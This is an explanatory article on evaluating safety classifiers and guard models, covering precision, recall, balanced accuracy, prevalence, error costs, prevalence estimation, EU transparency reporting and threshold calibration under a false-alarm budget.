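A simple way to test a score is to apply it to a classifier that flags every item. Such a classifier catches all harmful content but doesn't distinguish it from benign content, and a good score should show that failure. The table compares this classifier with the useful one from the earlier invented example, which has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.95.

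| Score | Flags everything, 90% harmful | Useful classifier, 90% harmful | Useful classifier, 50% harmful | Useful classifier, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.900 | 0.994 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| True positive rate | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| True negative rate | 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| F1 | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.766 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
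| Youden's J | 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.657 | 0.851 | 0.746 |

On the set that is 90% harmful, the classifier that flags everything has a slightly higher F1 than the useful one and almost the same accuracy. Its true negative rate of 0 shows that it flags all the harmless content too. Balanced accuracy and J also reveal the problem, because they have the same values as for a classifier that flags at random. The Matthews formula gives zero divided by zero here. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the empty cells with a tiny number and get a value of 0 as that number approaches zero.

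The last three columns describe one classifier on three different mixes. Precision, accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation all change with the mix, while the true positive rate, the true negative rate, balanced accuracy and J stay the same. Opitz proves that balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, stays the same when the number of items in either class is multiplied by a constant, whereas macro-F1 changes. The result assumes that the added items are as hard to classify as the old ones, so adding hard negatives can still lower balanced accuracy.

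When harmful items are rare, a few extra false alarms can lower precision sharply. Only 6.5% of the 945 replies in one *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* test are harmful. Fifteen additional false alarms and one additional miss reduced the guard's precision from 0.689 to 0.568. These figures imply that its true negative rate fell only from about 97.4% to 95.7%.

The choice of score can change which classifier looks better. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 83 broke a safety rule.

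| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 |

They conclude that Judge A is better and that choosing by accuracy or F1 gives the wrong judge. This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing how often models break a rule, since A has the higher J. They also simulated 100,000 such choices. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge that best ranked the models 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1.

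For an operator who wants to block violations, choosing Judge A means catching 16 more violations but raising 64 more false alarms, or four for each additional catch. Accuracy gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy on this set gives a miss 11 times the weight, because there are 11 times as many benign replies as harmful ones. Neither weighting reflects how bad each error is for the operator, who should prefer A only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues themselves advise looking at the separate error rates alongside balanced accuracy, and note that some safety teams may put catching violations first.

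### What current evaluations report

Kang and colleagues report the true positive rate, the false positive rate and F1 for the 19 guards in *POLY-GUARD*. They include the true positive rate because missing harm is critical, and the false positive rate because a guard can catch more harm by flagging aggressively. They leave out measures that need a numeric score because commercial services such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail may return only a decision. Guards such as Llama Guard provide probabilities for their answers, but the researchers see no clear evidence that these reliably estimate the chance of harm.

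*POLY-GUARD* reports that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version, 0.485 against 0.423, and presents this as evidence that size alone does not make guards better. But its dataset has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667, and tossing a coin would give 0.50. On one set of human resources items, the smaller guard's F1 of 0.482 and true positive rate of 0.464 imply a false positive rate of about 0.46. It flagged harmful and benign items about equally often, so its J was roughly zero. The larger guard's J on those items was also poor, at about 0.06, but its F1 was only 0.274. The smaller guard had a higher F1 because it flagged more items, and these results give no sign that it recognized harm better.

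Most guards in that benchmark flagged too little, which Kang and colleagues call a conservative bias. On social media content, average precision was 0.701 and the average true positive rate was 0.479. For any single classifier, precision exceeds the true positive rate exactly when misses outnumber false alarms, because precision is TP/(TP + FP) and the true positive rate is TP/(TP + FN).

A test set with no benign content can't show whether a classifier flags too much, because a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect true positive rate. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* includes seven groups of items with no benign content, and rightly reports only the true positive rate for them.

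### Whether catching harm should come first

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) argues that recall, the true positive rate, is the critical metric for safety because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. It ranks 14 open guards by their recall on 79,331 items. The table shows five of them, with false positive rates calculated from the published results, and a hypothetical guard that flags everything.

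| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen Guard 4B | 0.840 | 0.688 | 0.756 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.455 | 0.822 | 0.586 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.249 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.07 | 0.59 |

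A guard that flags everything would rank first by recall and, even by F1, ahead of eight of the 14 real guards. Qwen Guard, the benchmark's winner, wrongly flagged 46% of benign items and ranks seventh on balanced accuracy, where Nemotron Safety leads.

The benchmark's mix of harmful and benign items also makes its precision figures higher than they would be in most applications. Benign items make up 45.3% of the set, so even a guard that flagged at random would have a precision of about 0.55. All the benign items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with automatic toxicity scores. The other three sources contain only harmful items, so every guard's precision on them is 1.0, regardless of how often it wrongly flags benign content. On RealToxicityPrompts alone, Qwen Guard's precision is 0.605, compared with 0.688 on the full benchmark.

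Harsh and colleagues also varied the toxicity score above which an item counts as harmful, while the guards' flags stayed the same. Between the lowest and highest cutoffs, the share of harmful items fell from 90.6% to 24.4%, and Qwen Guard's precision fell from 0.965 to 0.338. The experiment changed the labels of borderline items as well as the share of harmful items, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. But it shows that a precision figure means little unless the share of harmful items is reported with it.

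The labels are another reason to be cautious about the false positive rates. The toxicity score is an average over a prompt and the text that followed it, but the researchers say they evaluated only prompts. If the guards never received the text that followed, some of their apparent errors may be correct classifications of the prompt alone. Many benign items may also score close to the cutoff and be harder to classify than ordinary requests.

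Qwen Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. This raised its recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and moved it from tenth place to first, but lowered its precision from 89.12% to 68.79%, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. The false positive rate, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 7% to 46%. The guard caught some 16,000 more harmful items but wrongly flagged some 14,000 more benign ones. Its balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69, so the change made the guard much stricter but no better at separating harmful from benign content.

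Several researchers therefore give false alarms more weight. Hu argues that excessive flagging silences users and overwhelms the people who review flagged content. *TRACE* treats excessive flagging as a severe failure in Llama Guard 2, which wrongly blocked safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.57% on XSTest for its guard, Arbiter. It also reports the false positive rate of 4.80% (12 of the 250 safe prompts), because that figure shows directly how often harmless prompts with alarming words trigger a flag. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later guard with a lower false positive rate than Arbiter and presents that reduction as an improvement in its own right.

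Recall alone isn't enough to rank guards, because the number of false alarms matters as well as the harm each one does. Harsh and colleagues may be right that a miss usually does more damage than a false alarm. A bomb recipe that reaches a user is worse than a refused question about fireworks. On their benchmark, replacing Nemotron Safety with Qwen Guard would catch about 2,900 more harmful items and wrongly flag about 5,300 more benign ones, which is fewer than two extra false alarms for each extra catch. If only 1% of the items were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, there would be more than 200 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Hu likewise finds in a cost comparison that the best choice depends on how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

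## Carrying test results over to real traffic

Many test sets contain about as many harmful items as benign ones, but harmful content is usually rare in real traffic. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The share removed differs somewhat from the share that was harmful, since Meta misses some violations and removes some innocent posts. When harmful content is this rare, a classifier that did well on an evenly split test set can flag far more benign items than harmful ones.

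### How precision depends on prevalence

Prevalence, written p, is the share of items that are harmful. Out of N items, pN are harmful, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its true positive rate (TPR). The other (1 − p)N items are benign, and the classifier flags a share of those equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels out:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

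Suppose the invented classifier from the earlier examples, with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 900 of the harmful requests and 5% of the 999,000 benign ones, or 49,950. Only 900 of its 50,850 flags are correct, so its precision is 1.8%. The table compares its scores on the even test set and on this traffic, and adds a program that never flags anything.

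| Score | Classifier, test set (50% harmful) | Classifier, traffic (0.1% harmful) | Never flags, traffic (0.1% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| True negative rate | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.018 | undefined |
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0 |

The classifier is more accurate on the traffic than on the test set, but the program that flags nothing is almost five percentage points more accurate than the classifier on that traffic. The classifier's F1 and Matthews correlation are far lower on the traffic than even on the earlier set with 10% harmful items.

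Another way to write the formula is with odds, the number of harmful items per benign item. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by TPR / FPR, which is 18 for this classifier. In the traffic the odds start at 1 to 999, so after a flag they are 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. The flag is evidence of harm, but harmful items are so rare in the traffic that most flagged items are still benign.

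Lowering the false positive rate would raise precision more than catching more harmful requests would. If the classifier caught every harmful request, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. To reach 50% precision while still catching 90% of harmful requests, it would need a false positive rate of 0.09%, about 1/55 of its present rate.

All this assumes that the items in the traffic are about as hard to classify as those in the test. The classifier in the earlier example flags 20% of hard negatives and 0.5% of ordinary requests, so its false positive rate on an even mix of the two is 10.25%. If it catches 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of the traffic is harmful, the formula gives a precision of 0.9%. But if only 1% of the benign traffic consists of hard negatives, the real precision is about 11%. The tester should therefore reweight both the benign and the harmful test items to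 match the traffic before using the formula.

### Putting a cost on each error

A precision of 1.8% may or may not be acceptable. It means about 55 false alarms for each harmful request caught, which would be absurd for mild profanity and might be reasonable for instructions on making a nerve agent. Hu makes this trade-off explicit with a formula for the average cost per item:

R = (1 − p) × FPR + p × k × miss rate.

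A false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as k, where k is the number of false alarms the operator considers as bad as one miss.

The value of k depends on the type of harm and on how the system responds to a flag. If a flag blocks the user, a false alarm turns away a customer. If it only sends the message to a second, slower check, a false alarm uses a little computing time, so k is much higher for the same harm. An operator tracking several categories of harm can calculate the harm from misses separately for each and add up the results. The formula also counts every false alarm as equally bad, which may not be true if the same few users receive most of them.

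Hu used it to compare general-purpose models at five prevalences from 1% to 50%, with k set to 1, 5 or 10. Qwen2.5-32B ranked best in nine of the 15 combinations. OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, ranked best in five, mostly where harm was rare. Gemma-2-9B ranked best only where half the items were harmful and a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm.

This comparison leaves out the option of using no classifier. Flagging nothing causes no false alarms but misses all harmful content, so its cost is p × k. The table gives the costs, calculated from Hu's published error rates, for the five combinations that OLMo won. It also includes gpt-4.1-mini, which wasn't part of the comparison.

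| Prevalence | k | Flag nothing | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Flagging nothing costs less than using OLMo in all five rows. An operator who chose OLMo because it was the cheapest classifier on the list would have been better off without it, at least at the threshold Hu tested. The problem is with these classifiers rather than the task, since gpt-4.1-mini costs less than flagging nothing in two of the five rows, though flagging nothing is still the cheapest option in the other three.

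The other simple alternative is to flag everything, which misses nothing and has a loss of 1 − p. In the one combination that Gemma won, flagging everything has a loss of 0.50 and Gemma has a loss of 0.51. The difference is well within the sampling error, so Gemma has no demonstrable advantage there over flagging everything.

A classifier is worth using only if it costs less than both alternatives. It beats flagging nothing when

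k > (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR),

and the right-hand side is simply the number of false alarms per harmful item caught. For the invented classifier in the million requests, it is 55.5. The classifier beats flagging everything as long as k is below about 9,500. So it is useful to an operator who considers a miss at least 56 times as bad as a false alarm, but not thousands of times worse.

### Net benefit

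Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether a test for a rare disease is worth using. Medical researchers often answer it with decision-curve analysis, which expresses the result as a net benefit:

net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR / k.

The first term is the share of all items that are harmful and caught. The second is the share that are false alarms, divided by k because it takes k false alarms to cancel out one catch. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a classifier with a negative net benefit is worse than flagging nothing. Net benefit contains the same information as Hu's cost, since it equals (pk − R) / k, where pk − R is the saving compared with flagging nothing.

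Medical papers usually give k indirectly, as the probability of disease at which a doctor would be undecided about treatment. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is the probability of harm at which flagging an item and passing it would be equally bad, which is 1 / (1 + k). An operator who sets k at 10 should flag any item with more than a 9.1% chance of being harmful. Some people find it easier to name this probability than to say how many refused customers are as bad as one miss.

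A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of these probabilities, alongside the curves for flagging nothing and flagging everything. The next table does the same for the million requests. Each value is the number of harmful requests caught, minus one for every k false alarms.

| k | Probability at which the operator is undecided | Classifier | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
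| 10 | 9.1% | −4,095 | −98,900 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | −99 | −18,980 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 401 | −8,990 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 850 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 895 | 900 | 0 |

At k = 100, the classifier is worth as much as one that catches 401 harmful requests with no false alarms. The table also helps when people in an organization disagree about k. If one manager says 100 and another says 1,000, both should want the classifier. If either says 10, they need to settle that disagreement before they can decide.

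### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Precision, cost and net benefit all depend on the prevalence, which operators rarely know. They do know how often the classifier flags something. In any mix of traffic,

flag rate = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p),

where TNR is the true negative rate. This is the formula Collot and colleagues used for a judge that measures rule-breaking. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves it for p and gets

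p = (flag rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The numerator is the share of traffic flagged minus the share that would be flagged if all the traffic were benign, and the denominator is Youden's J. The classifier in the example flags 50,850 of a million requests, or 5.085%. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate leaves 0.085%, and dividing by 0.85 gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%.

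Several recent papers apply the correction to language models that act as judges, for example by marking another model's answers as right or wrong. A judge can label many thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors bias the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, this judge accepts 60%, and the correction returns the estimate to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%. Researchers estimate the judge's two error rates from a smaller calibration set labeled by people, and the method also produces a confidence interval for the corrected figure.

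The correction works far less well when harm is rare. Suppose the true negative rate in the example is 95.0%, but the tester's estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points.

| Estimated true negative rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 94.9% | −0.02% |
| 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 95.1% | 0.22% |

One estimate of the share of harmful items is impossible, and the other is more than twice the true value. A test with 1,000 benign items measures the false positive rate to within about 1.4 points, which is far too imprecise. Measuring it to within 0.1 point would take around 180,000 labelled benign items that closely resemble the real traffic. If harmful items made up 10% of the traffic, an error of 0.1 point in the false positive rate would barely matter, because the estimate would stay between 9.9% and 10.1%.

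*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate is also unreliable when the classifier is weak. When J is small, the formula divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the numerator become large errors in the estimate and the confidence interval can widen sharply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the estimator among several alternatives and notes that it requires a judge that does better than random guessing. The rates measured on the calibration set must also hold for the new data. A negative estimate can be a sign that they don't. For example, if a classifier had a false positive rate of 5% in testing but flags only 2% of the traffic, the estimate is −3.5%, and the benign test items were almost certainly harder to classify than ordinary requests.

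The flag rate does give a simple check on false alarms, and the operator can measure it without labelling anything. Wrong flags can't outnumber all flags, so the false positive rate in the traffic is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − p. When harm is known to be very rare, nearly all flags are false and the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. In the example, the flag rate is 5.085% and the false positive rate is 5%.

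*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines another estimator, called PPI++. For traffic it would start from a random sample that people have labelled, and adjust the result if the classifier flags an unusual share of that sample:

p = harmful share of the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample).

If the sample has a higher share of flagged items than the traffic as a whole, it probably contains too many harmful items, and the formula lowers the estimate. The factor λ sets the size of the adjustment, and the researcher chooses it to reduce random error. This method doesn't need a true negative rate from a separate test, but how much it helps depends on how closely the flags match the labels. If the labelled sample is small compared with the traffic, the best λ removes a share of the sampling variance equal to the square of the Matthews correlation.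 For the invented classifier, that share is about 72% on an even mix but only 1.5% in the million requests, so when harm is rare, the operator needs nearly as many labels as without the classifier.

### Measuring the rates in live traffic

An operator can avoid some of these assumptions by labelling real traffic. Precision is the easier rate to measure, because it concerns only flagged items. If reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 of the 50,850 flagged requests, they should find about 18 harmful ones. The 95% interval for precision would be 1.1% to 2.8%, which is enough to show that most flags are wrong.

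The true positive rate depends on how many harmful requests the classifier missed, and those are among the unflagged ones. In the example, 100 of the 949,150 unflagged requests are harmful, or about one in 9,500. Reviewers would have to label around 95,000 unflagged requests to find ten harmful ones, which would take nearly 800 hours at 30 seconds each.

A smaller sample will often contain no harmful requests. If reviewers find none in a random sample of n items, the harmful share of the whole group could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The table applies this limit, treating the 900 correct flags as known.

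| Unflagged requests labelled, with no harmful ones found | Missed requests could number up to | True positive rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,847 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 285 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 28 | 97% |

Reviewers' mistakes can also make the estimated true positive rate much too low. If reviewers wrongly mark one in 1,000 benign requests as harmful, they would count about 949 false misses for every 100 real ones in unflagged traffic, and the estimate would be 46% instead of 90%. Each apparent miss therefore needs a second review. The same error rate would hardly affect the precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests.

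Sampling by score can reduce the amount of labeling needed. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed requests are among the 20,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores. Reviewers who label 5,000 of these at random should find about 15 harmful ones. Each stands for four requests, so the estimate for this group is 60. If they label another 5,000 from the remaining 929,150 requests, they will probably find none of the other 40 harmful ones. If they do find one, it stands for 186 requests, and the estimated number of misses rises from 60 to 246. Score-based sampling is efficient for harmful requests that score just below the flagging threshold, but finding those with very low scores still takes a lot of labeling. Using other classifiers to choose what to label helps only where they give higher scores to the harmful requests that this one misses.

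User complaints are easier to collect, but they mostly provide evidence about false alarms. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses appeals to examine whether a spike in Meta's removals came from blocking more harmless posts. It finds that the total number of appeals stayed level, then looks at how many succeeded. Many people never appeal, though, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Appeals also can't be used to estimate the true positive rate, because someone who receives bomb instructions has no reason to complain that the classifier missed the request.

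### What EU law requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish some of these rates. Under Article 15(1)(e), their transparency reports must describe any automated content moderation, including its purposes, its safeguards and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break the indicators down by official language. Most micro and small enterprises are exempt from the Article 15 reports.

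The Act doesn't define the indicators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides templates for reporting accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each moderation system. Platforms must also explain in writing how they calculated the figures. The regulation lists the true positive rate, the true negative rate and the false positive rate as examples of indicators they may discuss there, but the numerical template has no field for the last two. Platforms must report recall "for automatically removed content", which is odd because recall depends on harmful content that the system did not remove. The written part must also include a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to violating content.

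The very large platforms first used the templates for the second half of 2025 and published the results in early 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight of them. If a platform measured all three indicators on the same items, a reader can work out what share of those items broke the rules:

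share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision).

The numerator is the share of all items the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors (misses plus false alarms) per violating item. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the published figures, allowing for rounding where a platform reported an accuracy of 1.00.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
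|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value |

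Facebook's figures are plausible for real traffic. They also show that accuracy means little there, since a system that missed 48% of violating content had an accuracy that rounds to 100%. YouTube's figures are more extreme: on a million items with this mix, its system would catch about 16 violations and miss about 10,800. Its accuracy would be 98.9%, the same as that of a program that removed nothing. The low recall may reflect an unusual definition rather than a real failure to detect violations. YouTube reported ads separately, with a recall of 0.9996.

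The figures from Pinterest, X and TikTok can't describe ordinary posts, because most posts on these platforms don't break the rules. The platforms may have tested their systems on content that was already under suspicion, or measured the indicators on different samples. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of items, because its precision and recall would put accuracy at about 0.89 or higher on any mix of harmful and harmless items, and it reported a lower figure. Ranking the eight platforms by any of these columns would therefore be a mistake, even though they all filled in the same template.

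The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A system that works well in English and poorly in Maltese could look fine in most of these reports.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). For the previous half-year, Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", which matches the precision in the table. If that rate held in 2026, TikTok's systems wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in six months. These numbers aren't enough to calculate how many violating uploads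 stayed online, which would require a reliable recall figure for the same traffic, or what share of innocent uploads TikTok removed, which would require the number of innocent uploads.

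## Setting the threshold under a false-alarm budget

An operator who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can choose the threshold that minimizes the weighted total of misses and false alarms. That number can be hard to name, and it may be easier to set a false-alarm budget, which is the share of benign requests the system may wrongly flag. The operator then chooses the threshold that catches the most harmful content while keeping the false positive rate within the budget.

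### Curves that cover every threshold

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Both rates are 0 when the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and both are 1 when it flags everything.

The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.6, and two benign items score 0.7 and 0.6. Of the four pairs of one harmful and one benign item, the harmful item scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

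AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve, but an operator with a small false-alarm budget can use only the far left of it, where the false-positive rate is low. Suppose classifier A scores 80% of harmful items above every benign item and scores the other 20% like benign items. Classifier B gives all harmful items the same distribution of scores as the highest-scoring fifth of benign items. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a 1% false-positive rate, A catches about 80% of harmful items and B catches 5%.

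| | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Classifier B | 0.90 | 5% | 25% | 100% |

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, A catches 16 times as much harmful content as B. B is better only if the operator can tolerate a false positive rate above about 17%.

A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flags that are correct, against recall, the true positive rate. If 1% of items are harmful and classifiers A and B both run at a 1% false positive rate, about 45% of A's flags are correct, compared with 5% of B's. The curve shows this difference, but it also changes with the share of harmful items. The area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall, and a classifier that ranks items at random gets an area about equal to the share of harmful items. Areas from test sets with different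 shares of harmful items therefore aren't comparable.

Drawing either curve requires a numeric score, even for a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* uses the score described earlier, based on the probability of the guard's first word. If the guard always writes the more likely of the two words, its normal output corresponds to a threshold of about 0.5. With the score, the tester can try any other threshold.

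In the paper, the area under the precision-recall curve computed from these scores was 0.654 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.970 for a version fine-tuned on Taiwanese text. Of the 665 prompts tested, 20% were harmful, so a random ranking would get about 0.20.

A change in training can also move a guard along its curve without improving the curve. The researchers trained two more versions on balanced data, one of them with extra harmful prompts written by a language model. The areas under their curves were almost identical, at 0.950 with the extra prompts and 0.952 without. The published rates imply that the version trained with the extra prompts raised 5 false alarms on the 532 benign prompts and caught 128 of the 133 harmful ones, while the other raised 9 and caught 130. Moving the threshold might have had much the same effect as adding the prompts.

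### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A tester who knows the budget can report the true positive rate at that point on the curve. *ExpGuard* does this for false positive rates of 1% and 5%, using its own test set of financial, medical and legal content. The table compares the ExpGuard model with WildGuard. The "normal output" columns show the rates when each guard outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

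| Guard and text | F1 | Recall, normal output | False positive rate, normal output | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard, prompts | 93.3% | 89.5% | 2.4% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 84.4% | 75.3% | 3.2% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| ExpGuard, responses | 92.7% | 89.5% | 6.8% | 64.2% | 86.6% |
| WildGuard, responses | 77.4% | 62.9% | 1.1% | 64.2% | 82.0% |

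At a false positive rate of 1%, the two guards catch the same share of harmful responses, and at 5% ExpGuard leads by less than five points. Most of its 15-point F1 lead on responses, which the paper presents as a major result, therefore came from flagging more readily. On prompts, ExpGuard is better at separating harmful from benign content, since it leads by 19 points at 1% and 13 points at 5%.

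The recall figures are averages over the three fields, and some of the individual results are weak. At 1% false positives, ExpGuard catches 42.7% of harmful medical responses, fewer than WildGuard's 47.7%. The estimates are also rough, because the published rates imply that the test contains only about 124 benign legal responses, and a 1% limit allows just one false alarm among them.

Both guards do worse on public benchmarks. ExpGuard's average recall on prompts is 58.1% at a 1% false-positive rate and 78.4% at 5%. On responses, its recall is 30.7% and 55.1% at the same rates. WildGuard has an F1 of 80.8% on Aegis 2.0 prompts, but it wrongly flags 41.2% of the benign ones. With a threshold strict enough to reduce that to 5%, it would catch only 11.4% of the harmful prompts.

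### Choosing the threshold before the traffic arrives

A tester can use the labels of the test items to find the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, using a separate set of benign items called a calibration set, and the actual false positive rate may then be higher than planned.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies an established statistical method that limits this risk. In its simplest form, the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m benign calibration items and flags only items that score above it. Let a be the budget. The threshold is too low if more than a share a of all benign traffic scores above it. For that to happen, every one of the m calibration items must have come from the lower-scoring remainder, which is less than a share 1 − a of the traffic. The chance of this is at most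 (1 − a)^m. If the operator accepts a chance d of exceeding the budget, then (1 − a)^m must be no larger than d, which gives

m ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a).

The table shows the smallest calibration set for 95% confidence, where d = 0.05.

| False-alarm budget | Benign items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are minimums. With 59 items and the threshold set at the highest score, the actual false positive rate averages about 1/60, or 1.7%, so the operator uses only a third of the 5% budget and loses recall.

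A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. The operator can use the r-th highest benign score, provided that

Σ C(m, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)^(m − i) ≤ d, summing over i from 0 to r − 1.

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, and the sum is the chance that fewer than r of the m items fall in the highest-scoring fraction a of benign traffic. With 372 items and a budget of 5%, the operator can set the threshold at the 12th highest score, which gives an average false positive rate of 3.2%.

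The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how much harmful content the classifier catches. It also requires calibration items that are independent of each other and come from the same kind of traffic the classifier will screen, so fifty-nine rewordings of one recipe question would provide very little evidence about the false-alarm rate.

### What counts as one false alarm

A budget of 5% can mean 5% of messages, conversations or completed tasks. Gao calls the unit the budget applies to the "operational unit", and a plainer name is "alarm unit". If one flag stops an agent's whole task, the user cares about the share of tasks that stop, while the tester may have measured the share of messages.

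If a harmless task contains n messages and the classifier wrongly flags each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, this chance rises quickly as n increases.

| Messages in the task | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Messages in one task usually resemble each other, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. If we don't assume independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten messages can be anywhere from 5%, if the classifier always flags all ten or none, to 50%, if it never flags more than one. More test messages won't narrow this range unless the tester also knows which messages belong to the same task.

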